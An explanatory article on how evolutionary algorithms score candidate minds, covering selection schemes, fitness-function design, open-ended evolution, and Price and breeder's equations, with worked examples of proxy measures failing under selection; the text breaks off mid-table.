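# Fitness functions for evolving artificial minds: how candidates are scored and how proxy measures fail

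## How evolutionary algorithms score and select candidates

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search procedure modelled on biological evolution. It scores candidate solutions to a problem, then makes new candidates by copying the better ones with small random changes. The rule that assigns the scores is called the fitness function. Engineers have used these algorithms since the 1960s, mostly on problems where it is easy to check how good a solution is but hard to find the best one, such as routing a delivery truck.

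Some researchers use the same procedure to look for minds or parts of minds, such as networks that remember or plan, perhaps even networks with conscious experience. Evolving artificial neural networks is called neuroevolution. The announcement *neuroevolution book* (Miikkulainen, 2025) presents a textbook that reviews decades of work on building intelligent agents this way. Minds are hard to check as well as to find, because a network's understanding has no agreed unit, unlike the length of a truck's route. The experimenter therefore has to distinguish the target property from the proxy measure. The target property is what she wants the evolved system to have, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy measure is a quantity she can measure and scores in its place. An evolutionary algorithm does little except optimise this measure, which exposes it to Goodhart's law. The law, named after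 the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it.

### Why evolve a mind at all

Researchers usually turn to evolution because it has already produced intelligence once. *Seq103* (2026), a preprint on evolving compact networks for sequence data, observes that the principles of intelligence and consciousness remain far from understood, while evolution is the only known process to have produced natural intelligence. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes how that process began with self-replicating molecules some 3.8 billion years ago and led, without a designer, to a brain with roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Designing a mind would require a full specification of intelligence, which nobody has. Selective breeding can work without one, as long as the breeder can tell which candidates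 do better. Farmers bred faster horses for centuries by seeing which ones won, without knowing what a gene was.

Biological evolution is a limited precedent for evolving artificial minds. It shows that selection can produce intelligence, but not that it can do so with a limited amount of computer time. Most lineages on Earth, such as bacteria, had the same 3.8 billion years and never evolved a brain. *Seq103* also leaves open whether current algorithms carry out genuine evolution or only simulate it, and warns that rising fitness and growing complexity may not settle the question. A breeder's advantage depends on being able to tell better candidates from worse ones, which is difficult when the candidates are minds.

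### The loop

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher wants to evolve a small neural network with spatial memory, one that remembers where it found food and goes back there. She lets each network steer a simulated creature around a walled arena and counts the food items the creature eats in a fixed time. This count is the proxy measure for memory, the target property.

1. The experimenter encodes each candidate as a string of numbers, here the strengths of the network's connections. The string is the candidate's genotype. A handful of random strings makes up the first population, meaning the set of candidates in play at one time.
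2. A program builds a working network from each genotype and runs it in the arena. The network, together with everything it does there, is the phenotype.
3. The fitness function takes the record of the run and returns a number.
4. A selection scheme turns those numbers into chances of becoming a parent.
5. The algorithm copies the parents' genotypes and alters a few entries at random (mutation). Often it also splices two parents together (crossover).
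6. The offspring replace the old population and the program returns to step 2, until some score is high enough or the computer time runs out.

Step 2 can generate millions of data points, covering every turn the creature makes and every neuron's activity at every moment. Step 3 reduces them to one number per candidate, and step 4 receives only that number. Mutation alters the genotype without regard to what would help, so the search gets its direction from selection. Branke, Andersen and Schmeck write in *Global Selection Methods for SIMD Computers* that without selection, an evolutionary algorithm would not differ much from a random walk.

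A common way to picture the search is as a fitness landscape, an image that the biologist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. It is a map of all possible genotypes, in which neighbours are one mutation apart and each point's height is its score. A population starts out scattered and tends to climb. It may well end on a low peak, since every single mutation from any peak leads down. Where the ground is flat, the scores offer no direction. Real genotypes have far more than two dimensions, and long level ridges may connect peaks that look separate in a drawing. The same map could carry a second set of heights for the target property, but the population climbs the scores. Nobody can plot the second set for memory, let alone for consciousness.

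### One generation with five candidates

Suppose the first five networks, A to E, eat 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 items.

Under fitness-proportional selection, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the sum of all scores. The sum here is 20, so E has a chance of 10/20 and A a chance of 1/20. Textbooks draw this as a roulette wheel on which each candidate has a slice proportional to its score, and the algorithm spins once for every parent it needs. A's slice runs from 0 to 0.05 of the way round, B's from there to 0.15, C's to 0.30, D's to 0.50, and E's covers the rest. If five spins stop at 0.66, 0.25, 0.94, 0.36 and 0.53, the parents are E, C, E, D and E. The algorithm copies each of them with a few mutations, and those five offspring form the next population, which has no descendants of A or B.

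Tournament selection works differently. The algorithm draws a small group at random, takes the best of the group as a parent, and repeats. With groups of two, five tournaments might be B against D, A against C, E against B, C against B and D against E, and the parents would be D, C, E, C and E. The exact chances follow from rank alone. Number the candidates from 1 (worst) to N (best). The winner has rank r or lower when both entrants do, which happens with probability (r/N)². Subtract the chance that both rank below r, and what remains is the formula that Branke and colleagues give for tournaments of two: (r² − (r − 1)²)/N². For E that is (25 − 16)/25, or 36%. (The formula assumes that a candidate goes back into the pool after each draw and so can meet itself. If the two entrants always differ, E's chance rises to 40% and A's falls to zero.)

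Now square every score. The networks are the same, they ate the same food, and their order from worst to best is the same.

| Candidate | Score | Chance, proportional | Squared score | Chance, proportional on squares | Chance, tournament of two, on either score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5% | 1 | 0.8% | 4% |
| B | 2 | 10% | 4 | 3.1% | 12% |
| C | 3 | 15% | 9 | 6.9% | 20% |
| D | 4 | 20% | 16 | 12.3% | 28% |
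| E | 10 | 50% | 100 | 76.9% | 36% |

On the new wheel, E covers everything past 0.23, so all five spins above land on E and the next generation is five mutated copies of it. The tournament results don't change, because the new scores rank the networks in the same order. A network that won 4 to 2 now wins 16 to 4.

Under proportional selection without mutation, one round on squared scores has the same expected effect as two rounds on the raw scores. This follows from *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, in which Goldberg and Deb find that after t rounds each candidate's expected share is proportional to its starting share times its score to the power t. Researchers raise scores to a power on purpose for this reason, and *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) lists this among the standard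 scaling techniques.

The scale of the scores can also weaken selection. If every network gets a bonus of 100 points for finishing the trial, the scores become 101, 102, 103, 104 and 110. Under proportional selection, E's chance drops to 21% and A's rises to 19%, so selection has almost no effect. A tournament still gives E a 36% chance.

Dang, Eremeev and Lehre (2019), in *Runtime Analysis of Fitness-Proportionate Selection on Linear Functions*, prove that selecting candidates in proportion to their scores can be extremely slow even on easy problems. In one such problem, the genotype is a string of n zeros and ones, and the score is the number of ones. Random strings score about half the maximum, so even a perfect string among them would get only about two copies in the next generation on average. At the standard mutation rate of one expected change per string, only about 37% of copies are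 unaltered. That leaves about 0.74 perfect copies on average, so good strings disappear faster than selection can multiply them. With a population larger than about n², the algorithm almost certainly needs a number of generations exponential in n. Applying a steep enough exponential function to the scores before selection makes the expected time polynomial.

Tournament selection does not have this problem with units. *Evolutionary algorithm-based analysis of gravitational microlensing lightcurves* (2012), an astronomy paper, notes that two fitness functions perform identically under its rank-based scheme whenever an order-preserving transformation connects them. Squaring the scores preserves their order if none is negative, but it would put −3 ahead of 2. The same holds for schemes that rank the whole population, because *Equivalence of Probabilistic Tournament and Polynomial Ranking Selection*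 (2008) points out that these schemes and tournament selection both depend only on rank.

The experimenter can still strengthen selection by making tournaments larger. With groups of three, E's chance rises from 36% to 49% and A's falls from 4% to under 1%. Schemes can differ greatly in what Goldberg and Deb call takeover time, the number of generations until copies of the best candidate fill all but one place in the population, with no mutation. For 256 candidates with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give around 10 generations for tournaments of two and around 1,400 for proportional selection. These figures indicate how strongly each scheme pushes the population towards whatever the score favours. They are a poor guide to how long a real search will take, because it also has to discover good candidates.

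Tournament selection uses only the order of candidates' scores, so it doesn't matter whether the experimenter counts food items or squares the count. But no selection scheme can fix a bad proxy, such as a food count used to measure memory if the two are unrelated.

Chance also affects selection. E has the highest score, but in five tournaments of two it fails to become a parent about 11% of the time. Many algorithms prevent such losses by carrying the best candidate over unchanged. Gulayeva and colleagues call this effect of chance selection noise, or genetic drift. One way they measure it is to count the generations a population takes to become uniform when every candidate has the same score. Under many common schemes, chance alone is enough to make the population uniform. The spread of a feature through an evolved population is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that selection favoured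 it, and weaker still when the population is small.

### Selection by survival and copying

The methods described so far use code to compute an explicit score for each candidate, which a selection scheme then uses. Some experimenters instead build a simulated world in which creatures spend energy to move, gain it by eating, and make a mutated copy of themselves once they have stored enough. Creatures that run out of energy die. No code scores or ranks them. An observer works out their fitness afterwards by counting descendants, which is how biologists use the word.

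Natural evolution is of this second kind, and *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* emphasizes this, arguing that genuine intelligence came from a process with no proxy objectives. This seems right as a description of the mechanism, but it is less clear how much it should reassure an experimenter. Natural selection had no proxy for intelligence because intelligence was not its target. Brains spread where they helped their owners leave descendants, and many successful organisms don't have one. An experimenter who wants to evolve a mind does have a target. If she builds a world where creatures survive and copy themselves, she is betting that its rules about energy, food and space make a mind necessary for survival. Creatures that breed fast and remember nothing may do well under those rules. Removing the explicit score means candidates can no longer satisfy it in the wrong way, but what the world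 favours can still differ from what the experimenter wanted.

An explicit score can favor a candidate that lacks the ability the experimenter wants. Suppose that, in the arena, E eats its ten items by following the wall, where the food is thickest, and has no memory. D eats only four, but it returns to places where it found food before, and is the network the experimenter was looking for. The tournament gives E a 36% chance of becoming a parent and D 28%. These chances would be the same if E had the memory instead, or if both or neither had it, because selection depends only on the score. D's memory can reach the next generation only if D is selected as a parent.

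## Turning a hard-to-define property into a fitness score

An experimenter who wants D's memory rather than E's wall-following needs a better score than a food count. The many ways to build one differ in how much of the solution she has to know beforehand. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, used this difference to sort some fifteen years of work on evolved robot controllers into seven classes. The table applies each class to a standard task in the field, finding a light and driving to it. The tailored example comes from the survey, and the others follow its definitions.

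| Class of fitness function | Prior knowledge built in | A score for driving to a light |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Closeness of the motor commands to those of a human driver |
| Behavioural | High | Points for turning towards the side where the light sensors are more active |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Points for moving at all, and in later generations for approaching the light |
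| Tailored | Moderate | Points for arriving, plus points for time spent facing the light |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Points for arriving, first in an empty arena and later among walls |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Points for arriving while a rival robot gets in the way |
| Aggregate | Very low | One point for arriving, by any route |

Nelson and colleagues favour the functions in the lower rows, because a score that assumes little about the solution leaves evolution free to find one nobody thought of. These functions should also suit someone who can't say how intelligence works. Most researchers nevertheless used functions from higher rows. Of the 53 entries in the survey's summary tables, 34 used behavioural or tailored functions and only 10 used aggregate ones.

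### Scoring against known answers

The most direct method is to collect inputs with known correct outputs, run every candidate on them and add up the errors. Alastair Channon (1996) did this as a trial run in his University of Sussex master's thesis, *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*. His networks had to compute XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The score was minus the sum of the errors over the four possible input pairs, so a perfect network got 0 and the worst possible one got −4. A network that never produced any output got −2, halfway up the scale, because zero is the right answer for two of the four pairs. After evolution found a perfect network, it went on to produce others that grew from more genetic rules but scored the same, because the score measured only the four outputs and not how a network arrived at them.

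Adding up errors also requires choosing a distance measure. Suppose two new candidates, A and B, must each produce four target outputs. A misses every target by 0.3. B matches three of them exactly and misses the fourth by 0.9.

| Measure of closeness | A | B | Closer candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute errors | 1.2 | 0.9 | B |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.36 | 0.81 | A |
| Largest single error | 0.3 | 0.9 | A |
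| Targets hit to within 0.1 | 0 | 3 | B |
| Targets hit to within 0.5 | 4 | 3 | A |

Squaring the food counts in the arena didn't change the networks' ranking, because the squaring came after the counting. Here the experimenter squares each error before adding them up, so a miss of 0.9 counts nine times as much as a miss of 0.3 instead of three times as much. That reverses the ranking, so even tournament selection now picks the other candidate. Squared error makes sense if the outputs steer a vehicle and one big mistake can crash it. If the outputs are four separate predictions and a near miss is worth nothing, B is better. The experimenter can't choose between these measures from the data alone, because the choice depends on what the outputs are for.

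The last two rows of the table count tests passed. This score depends on the chosen tolerance, since A passes no tests at 0.1 and all of them at 0.5, so it is no more objective than a distance. A pass count also ignores how large a miss is, so a candidate whose error falls from 0.9 to 0.6 gains nothing under either tolerance.

Passing a test is evidence about the cases tested, but not necessarily about others. Four tests cover every XOR input, but a network with spatial memory could be placed in any number of arenas, and a candidate can pass a fixed list of tests by memorising the answers. Nelson and colleagues add that data sets rich enough to teach a complex behaviour are usually unavailable, and that anyone who knew enough to write one could use that knowledge to design the controller by hand.

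### Scoring behaviour or results

An experimenter who has no list of right answers can reward specific behaviors. To evolve a robot that avoids obstacles, she might give it points whenever it turns after its front sensors detect something close. Nelson and colleagues point out that such robots learn to turn when their front sensors fire, which the designer believes will make them avoid objects, rather than learning to avoid objects as such. The score relies on her theory of the solution, so a robot that avoids collisions another way, such as by planning a route that stays away from walls, gets no credit.

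An aggregate score leaves out the theory and measures only the result. In the survey's example, a robot has to find objects and carry them to a nest, and its score is the number of objects there when time runs out. A random network can't navigate, recognise objects or find its way home, so every candidate in the first generation is likely to score zero, leaving no differences for selection to act on. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem, and it is much of the reason the higher rows are popular.

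The usual way round this is partial credit, which brings the designer's theory of how to do the task back into the score. If robots earn points for getting closer to a light, for example, a robot stuck behind a wall one metre from the light outranks a robot ten metres away in the right corridor. Staged training has a similar problem. The designer rewards a simple skill first, then a harder one once the population has learned it, so she has to choose the intermediate steps as well as the final goal. Nelson and colleagues see no guarantee that this is feasible for hard tasks. As a compromise, they suggest using a tailored score until some robots succeed occasionally, then switching to plain success or failure and letting the robots compete with each other.

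Competition makes the task harder without any change to the scoring rule. In pursuit experiments, one population evolves to catch and the other to escape, so each improvement on one side raises the standard for the other. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect. A win shows that a candidate beat the opponents it met, but it doesn't measure absolute ability. If pursuers and evaders both get worse, the pursuers may keep winning half their contests.

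### Putting several measures into one number

Most behavioural and tailored scores combine several terms. Nelson and colleagues describe one that Floreano and Mondada used in 1996 to evolve a small wheeled robot that drives around a maze without touching the walls. At each moment the robot earned

f = mean(v_left, v_right) × (1 − √|v_left − v_right|) × (1 − s),

where the v's are the speeds of its two wheels and s is the reading of its most active proximity sensor. With everything scaled from 0 to 1, the first factor rewards speed, the second rewards driving straight and the third rewards keeping clear of walls. After 50 generations the best network could drive around the maze indefinitely without a collision.

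Multiplying the three factors was an important choice because it prevents speed from making up for a collision, as it could if the factors were added or averaged. A robot that pushes straight into a wall at full power has factors of 1, 1 and 0, so its product is 0. A more careful robot with factors of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 has a product of 0.25. With averaging, the first robot would score 0.67 and the second 0.63, and evolution would breed from the robot pushing against the wall.

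Weights determine how much each measure counts towards the score. Suppose the experimenter in the arena now also counts how often each creature returns to a place where it found food before. E ate ten items and made no returns, while D ate four and made three. If the score is food plus w times returns, E gets 10 and D gets 4 + 3w, so D wins only if w is greater than 2, meaning that one return is worth more than two items of food. Nothing in the arena determines what w should be. She may well choose it by trial and error, which is how designers formulate most such functions, according to the survey. But if she raises w until D wins because she likes that network, the score reflects her opinion of D and is no longer independent evidence that D has a memory.

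Some candidates can't score highest at any weight. Suppose a third network, F, eats six items and returns once. It beats D only if w is below 1 and beats E only if w is above 4, so no weight puts it first, although it eats more than D and returns more often than E. Selecting by a weighted sum can systematically exclude compromises like this one. Some algorithms avoid choosing a weight by selecting on several measures separately.

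### Beauty as a comparison case

Beauty resembles intelligence in having no agreed definition, but it has one advantage for an experimenter, which is that people can look at a picture and say whether they like it. Researchers who evolve art have therefore tried scores that those who evolve minds can use only with difficulty. Johnson (2016), in *Fitness in Evolutionary Art and Music*, classified a large collection of papers, most of them from 2003 to 2012, by the basis of the score. Human judgement was the most common, with 56 papers, followed by fixed aesthetic measures with 41. (Some papers used both.)

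A human rater can score beauty without defining it. She can also change her mind during the run and reward a surprise that no formula written beforehand would have covered. People have trained robots the same way, giving feedback as they would to a dog, but Nelson and colleagues note that the trainer still relies on her own idea of how to do the task. A rater's taste may be the target property when evolving art, but her judgment is a proxy when evolving minds, since she can judge only whether a creature looks intelligent to her.

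The other drawback is that rating is tedious. Many robotics experiments used up to 100 candidates and 300 generations, which would mean rating 30,000 pictures, or about 42 hours of work at five seconds each. Johnson describes several ways to reduce this work. Dahlstedt proposed basic rules that reject the worst candidates before the rater sees them. Basa and colleagues replaced conscious ratings with recordings of the rater's brain activity, which they used to detect positive emotions. Hornby and Bongard trained a group of neural networks to predict a user's preferences and used the predictions once the networks' confidence was high enough, so that the user could spend her time on finer distinctions.

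A learned judge of this kind is a proxy for a proxy. Using one assumes that new pictures resemble those it was trained on, but evolution keeps producing pictures that nobody has seen before. In one project that Johnson reports, Machado and colleagues scored images with a face-recognition algorithm. Many of the winners looked nothing like faces, because they had evolved to fit quirks of the algorithm. Johnson found these images more interesting than ordinary faces would have been, which is a fair judgment of them as art, but someone trying to evolve faces would have to call the run a failure.

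Fixed formulas take fewer resources, but they require the designer to define the property again. One proxy in Johnson's survey is lack of compressibility, meaning that an image scores well if software can't shrink its file much. A detailed painting outscores a blank canvas, which shrinks to almost nothing, but random static is harder to compress than either and would score highest. The designer could reward a middling value instead, but choosing that value would be her own aesthetic judgment. Johnson's broader complaint is that a fixed measure never favours work that is creative in a way its designer didn't anticipate. He grants that many designers have more modest aims, and mentions a project intended to generate "alliterative drivel".

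A score can also leave out appearance. In *Implicit Fitness Functions for Evolving a Drawing Robot*, Bird, Husbands and colleagues wanted to give a robot with a pen as much autonomy as they could, so they scattered simulated food on the floor and gave the robot a point for each piece its lines crossed. Drawing used up energy. The best networks, with 40 neurons, drew sweeping curves that fanned out like the segments of an orange, with gaps just larger than a piece of food. That spacing covers the ground without crossing the same piece twice. With the same score, networks with 20 neurons mostly drew loops. The researchers specified no patterns, but the sizes of the food and the network largely account for the ones they got. They also acknowledged that a score with some artistic knowledge in it might produce better drawings for an exhibition.

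### Whether a score measures the intended property

Psychologists who design intelligence tests call this question construct validity. Testing a measure requires a set of cases whose status the experimenter knows on other grounds. For beauty, Johnson suggests applying the aesthetic measures to existing human artworks, or better, to a series of works that art historians regard as leading from the beginnings of a style to its peak. A measure that ranks the series backwards is flawed. Cases that clearly lack the property are just as useful. Random static is incompressible but plainly not beautiful, so incompressibility is not a good measure of beauty. Similarly, the silent network scores −2 on Channon's XOR test, so that score is no evidence of logic.

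For memory, she can build two clear cases by hand. One network stores the position of the last food it found. The other has no internal state, so it can't remember anything, and it follows the wall. If the second outscores the first, the food count isn't measuring memory in that arena. She can also take a network that evolved a high score and erase its internal activity every second. If it still eats as much as before, its score didn't depend on memory. A third check is to move the food away from the wall and see which networks still find it.

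Each of these checks rules out only one rival explanation, so a score can pass them all and still fail on a trick nobody considered. Passing them on hand-built networks is even weaker evidence that the score will work on evolved ones, because selection picks out unusual candidates that score well. I would trust the erasure test most, since she can repeat it on any network that evolves.

Intelligence in general is harder to score because there are few clear cases. Hahm's *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species* notes that there is no widely agreed measure of it, either among humans or across species. Inspecting the network has been little help so far. Nelson and colleagues write that it is hard to tell a well-trained network from a poorly trained one without running it, though some researchers hope that measures of information processing will change that. For consciousness,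 the experimenter can't even build the hand-made networks with and without the property, because she doesn't know what would produce it.

### Evolving without an explicit score

Channon thought it was a mistake to try to write such scores. In his view, researchers could reach an intelligence like that of a human or an ant either by understanding intelligence well enough to program it or by building something that outperforms its own specification. He thought the first route could not get all the way there. A fitness function for intelligence has the same problem, because it is itself a specification, or at least a guess at one. Since natural evolution produced new abilities without an explicit score, Channon concluded that artificial evolution should drop the score too and stop searching for a best organism. When he wrote that intelligence "calls for" such evolution, he meant that it would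 be well served by it, not that it was impossible otherwise.

*Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, by Channon and Damper, cites an attempt by Zaera, Cliff and Bruten to evolve artificial fish that swim in schools. Anyone can recognise a school of fish, but the three researchers failed to write a score that captured schooling, and they argued that writing one can be at least as hard as designing the fish's controller by hand. However, the argument they found most convincing was that their simulation was too simple for real schooling to arise, a problem that removing the score wouldn't have fixed.

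Channon's world was a grid, usually 20 squares by 20, whose opposite edges joined. Each organism had a neural network with outputs for five actions: mating with the organism in front, killing it, turning left, turning right and moving forward. These actions alone determined which organisms had offspring. The first successful organisms spun on the spot, constantly trying either to mate or to kill. Later organisms moved forward while killing. As these killers emptied the grid, networks appeared with internal loops that could keep them active without neighbours to stimulate them. Runs usually ended when very effective killers wiped out most of the population and then died, leaving a few organisms that could only spin.

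Although the simulated world now does the selecting, the experimenter still influences selection by writing that world's rules. In a later version that Channon and Damper describe, the first species to dominate every run turned in circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time. Its members mated with a neighbour just before killing it. This worked because a rule placed the newborn in the square beyond the mate, out of the killer's path. With a different rule about where offspring appear, killing one's mate might have been a poor strategy. The designer's preferences can also shape the rules. In his thesis, Channon randomised the order in which organisms acted because, under a simpler rule, certain behaviours took over and kept "more interesting" ones from emerging.

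Channon and Damper partly concede the point for worlds that other people built. They call energy conservation in PolyWorld, an earlier simulation with evolving neural networks, an implicit fitness function. They also find some artificial selection in Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, because the system deleted the oldest programs and was biased against those that caused errors. Johnson similarly says that art evolved in simulated ecosystems contains an "implied aesthetic measure", because the artist has decided that nature's kind of complexity is worth looking at.

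Their best reply is that organisms are part of each other's environment, so some selection comes from other organisms rather than from the designer. Channon and Damper report a species whose collective behaviour created a pressure that another species evolved to overcome, and nobody had programmed either one. I think this answers half of the objection, because it shows that the designer doesn't determine everything the world selects for. But it gives no reason to expect the selection that comes from other organisms to favour intelligence. Hahm, who supports the approach, claims only that it should at the very least yield increasingly prolific species.

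Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) made such worlds far larger in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, running populations of over 60,000 agents with no reward or objective. Besides energy, the agents needed water to survive and spare biomass to reproduce. Agents with a compass evolved long trips inland to find resources, and did so much more effectively than agents without one. Vision improved foraging and attacking. Both results were more reliable in large worlds. John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, an article from the Harvard institute where the team works, explains that in small worlds useful behaviours sometimes appeared and then vanished because of early accidents or harmful mutations.

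These experiments show that complex behaviour can evolve without a score. They also show how much the experimenter still decides. The team gave the agents memoryless networks to keep the computation simple, so selection in that world could never have produced the memory that our experimenter wants from her arena.

*How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) examines the minimal task an organism must complete before it may reproduce. In many artificial worlds, this threshold is a by-product of the other rules, so it is hard to vary systematically. In the Chromaria world, the experimenter can set it directly and compare strict settings with lenient ones. She must still decide what the task should be, which is difficult when the goal is to evolve a mind. But a threshold requires less specification than a complete ranking.

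She also needs a way to tell what she has evolved. Channon thought that late in some runs his organisms might be using spare inputs and outputs to recognise their own kind, since they seemed to kill most organisms they bumped into but not similar ones. He couldn't be sure, because the networks had too many connections for him to follow, and he listed finding a way to examine them as the first problem for further work.

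## How selecting on a proxy changes the target property

A network that reproduces passes on its whole genotype, including the genes for features that nobody scored. Biologists and animal breeders have long had equations for how selection on one feature changes another, and these also apply to networks in an arena. They show when breeding from the networks that eat the most will improve memory and when it will make memory worse.

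### The Price equation

George Price published his equation in the early 1970s. It splits the change in a population's average into a part that comes from selection and a part that comes from everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in this form:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- z is the property of interest in each candidate, z̄ is its population average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one generation.
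- w is the number of offspring a candidate leaves, and w̄ is the average number. If the population stays the same size, w̄ is 1.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of the two, meaning the average of w times z minus the product of their averages. It is positive when candidates with more of the property leave more offspring. This is the selection term.
- Δz is the difference between a candidate's offspring, on average, and the candidate itself. E(w Δz) averages this difference over the population, weighted by the number of offspring. In an evolutionary algorithm it mostly contains the effects of mutation and crossover.

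Each candidate contributes w offspring whose property averages z + Δz, so the average in the next generation is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting z̄ and multiplying by w̄ gives E(wz) − w̄z̄ + E(w Δz), where the first two terms are the covariance of w and z.

Suppose we could directly measure how many food locations each of the five networks in the arena remembers. The last two columns give the expected number of offspring in a population of five.

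| Network | Food eaten | Locations remembered | Offspring, proportional selection | Offspring, tournaments of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The average memory is 2 locations. Under proportional selection the average of w times z is 1.55, so the selection term is 1.55 − 2 = −0.45 and memory falls. Under tournaments the average is 2.08, so the selection term is 2.08 − 2 = +0.08 and memory rises slightly, because E's large lead in food counts no more than a narrow one would. Now suppose D's memory depends on a delicate circuit, and mutation leaves D's offspring with one location fewer than D on average, while the other networks' offspring remember as many as their parents. The second term is then −0.2 under proportional selection and −0.28 under tournaments, where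 D has more offspring. Average memory falls by 0.65 under proportional selection and by 0.20 under tournaments, even though tournament selection alone would raise it.

Frank also splits the selection term for cases where two features affect reproduction. If y is the second feature, the term becomes

β₁ Var(z) + β₂ Cov(y, z),

where each β measures how much the number of offspring rises with one feature while the other stays fixed. Let z be memory and y the food count. Under proportional selection the number of offspring depends on food alone, so β₁ is zero, and selection can change memory only through its covariance with food. In a world without an explicit score, like Channon's, β₁ could be positive, since memory might help an organism survive in several ways.

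The covariance between a trait and fitness doesn't show why they are related. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out that the trait may cause the fitness, the fitness may cause the trait, or a third factor may cause both. If average memory rises in the arena, memory may have helped the networks find food, or larger networks may both eat more and remember more. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from the equation alone, but they can by erasing the networks' internal activity.

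Critics have called the equation a tautology. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity and argues that its value lies in separating selection from everything else. As an identity, it can't predict many generations ahead without further assumptions. According to *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection*, today's covariance gives only the immediate response, because selection changes the covariance too. If a large population starts with equal numbers of the five networks and undergoes tournaments of two without mutation, average memory first rises from 2 to 2.08, then falls to 1.66 and then 0.79 as copies of E crowd out copies of D.

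### What the offspring inherit

Animal breeders use a simpler equation, which Frank derives from Price's:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is how far the average of the selected parents is above the population average. The response, R, is how far the offspring's average is above the population average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on. If the selected parents average 10 units above the population average and the heritability is 0.5, the offspring will average 5 units above it.

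Digital networks copy their genotypes almost perfectly, but their scores have a heritability below 1. A network may eat ten items because the food happened to land in front of it, and its offspring don't inherit that luck. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores from a single trial, the heritability is 0.5. Averaging scores over four independent trials cuts the variance due to luck to a quarter and raises the heritability to 0.8.

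Dividing S by the standard deviation of the trait gives the selection intensity, i, which lets breeders compare selection on different traits. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, uses it to give the correlated response, the change in an unselected trait y after selection on x:

CR = i · h_x · h_y · r_A · σ_y

Here h_x and h_y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, σ_y is the standard deviation of y, and r_A is the genetic correlation, the correlation between the parts of the two traits that parents pass on. The formula multiplies the response in the inherited part of x by the amount the inherited part of y rises per unit increase in the inherited part of x. The response in the inherited part of x is i h_x times that part's standard deviation.

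Breeders also measure the ordinary correlation between the traits as they appear, but this can be a poor guide to how selecting on one trait will change the other in the offspring. In Walsh's example, x has a heritability of 0.5 and y has one of 0.3. Selection on x leaves the parents 10 units above average in x and 5 units above average in y. The resulting change in the offspring's y could be positive, negative or zero, depending on the genetic correlation, so multiplying 5 by 0.3 to predict a gain of 1.5 is unreliable. In the arena, food that lands in a tight cluster gives a network both a high count and many returns to the same spot. If that is why the two are correlated, the selected parents will seem to have good memories, but their offspring will be no better at remembering than before.

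Selection on several traits at once is even harder to interpret. In Walsh's example with oil, protein and yield, protein rises among the selected parents even though selection acts directly against it. A score that combines food, speed and returns could be misread in the same way.

According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on selection, the breeder's equation also assumes that the expected value of offspring rises linearly with that of their parents and that the average stays constant without selection. Its predictions should be reasonable for one generation but much poorer after many. Evolved networks can easily break both assumptions, since a small change to one connection can destroy a behaviour and mutation usually does more harm than good, so the equation is more useful here as a warning about inheritance than as a way to make forecasts.

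### A correlation of 0.7

This example considers only the selected group and ignores inheritance. If the score and the target property are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.7, then candidates with a score of s have an average target property of 0.7s.

Under truncation selection, the experimenter keeps every candidate that scores above a cutoff. For the top 10%, the cutoff is 1.28, where the normal curve has a height of 0.1755. Dividing that height by the share selected gives the group's average score, 0.1755/0.10, or 1.76. The group's average for the property is 0.7 times that, or about 1.23. For the top 1%, the average score is 2.67 and the average for the property is 1.87. Tournaments of two select much more weakly. Their selection intensity is 0.56, so one round raises the property by about 0.39.

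The proxy works well here because stronger selection still finds better candidates, even though the score overstates the property by 0.53 in the top 10% and by 0.80 in the top 1%. Based on this example alone, it would make sense to select as strongly as the computing budget allows.

### Adding a hundred exploits

Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 candidates exploit the score. Each scores 6 but has a target property value of −2. The other 99,900 are as before.

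| Selected | Score, no exploits | Property, no exploits | Score, with exploits | Property, with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 1.23 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.87 | 3.03 | 1.50 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.36 | 6.00 | −2.00 |

Exploits make up only 1% of the top 10% of candidates and hardly affect the average, but they make up all of the top 0.1%. An experimenter who tried selecting the top 10% and then the top 1% would see the target property's average rise from 1.20 to 1.50, and might reasonably conclude that selecting even harder would help.

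She would not have spotted the problem by checking the correlation. Across the whole population, the exploits lower it only from 0.70 to about 0.67. A random sample could easily miss even that drop, because a sample of 100 candidates contains no exploits about 90% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 contains none about 37% of the time. A correlation measured before selection mostly describes ordinary candidates, but strong selection breeds from the highest scorers. Among the top 10%, the correlation is 0.37 even without exploits, because the scores there vary less, and it is close to zero with them.

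Gentle selection causes the same problem when the algorithm repeats it. After t generations of two-candidate tournaments without mutation, each candidate is in effect the highest-scoring of 2^t random members of the first population. In a very large population with the same share of exploits, the averages change as follows.

| Generation | Share of exploits | Average score | Average property |
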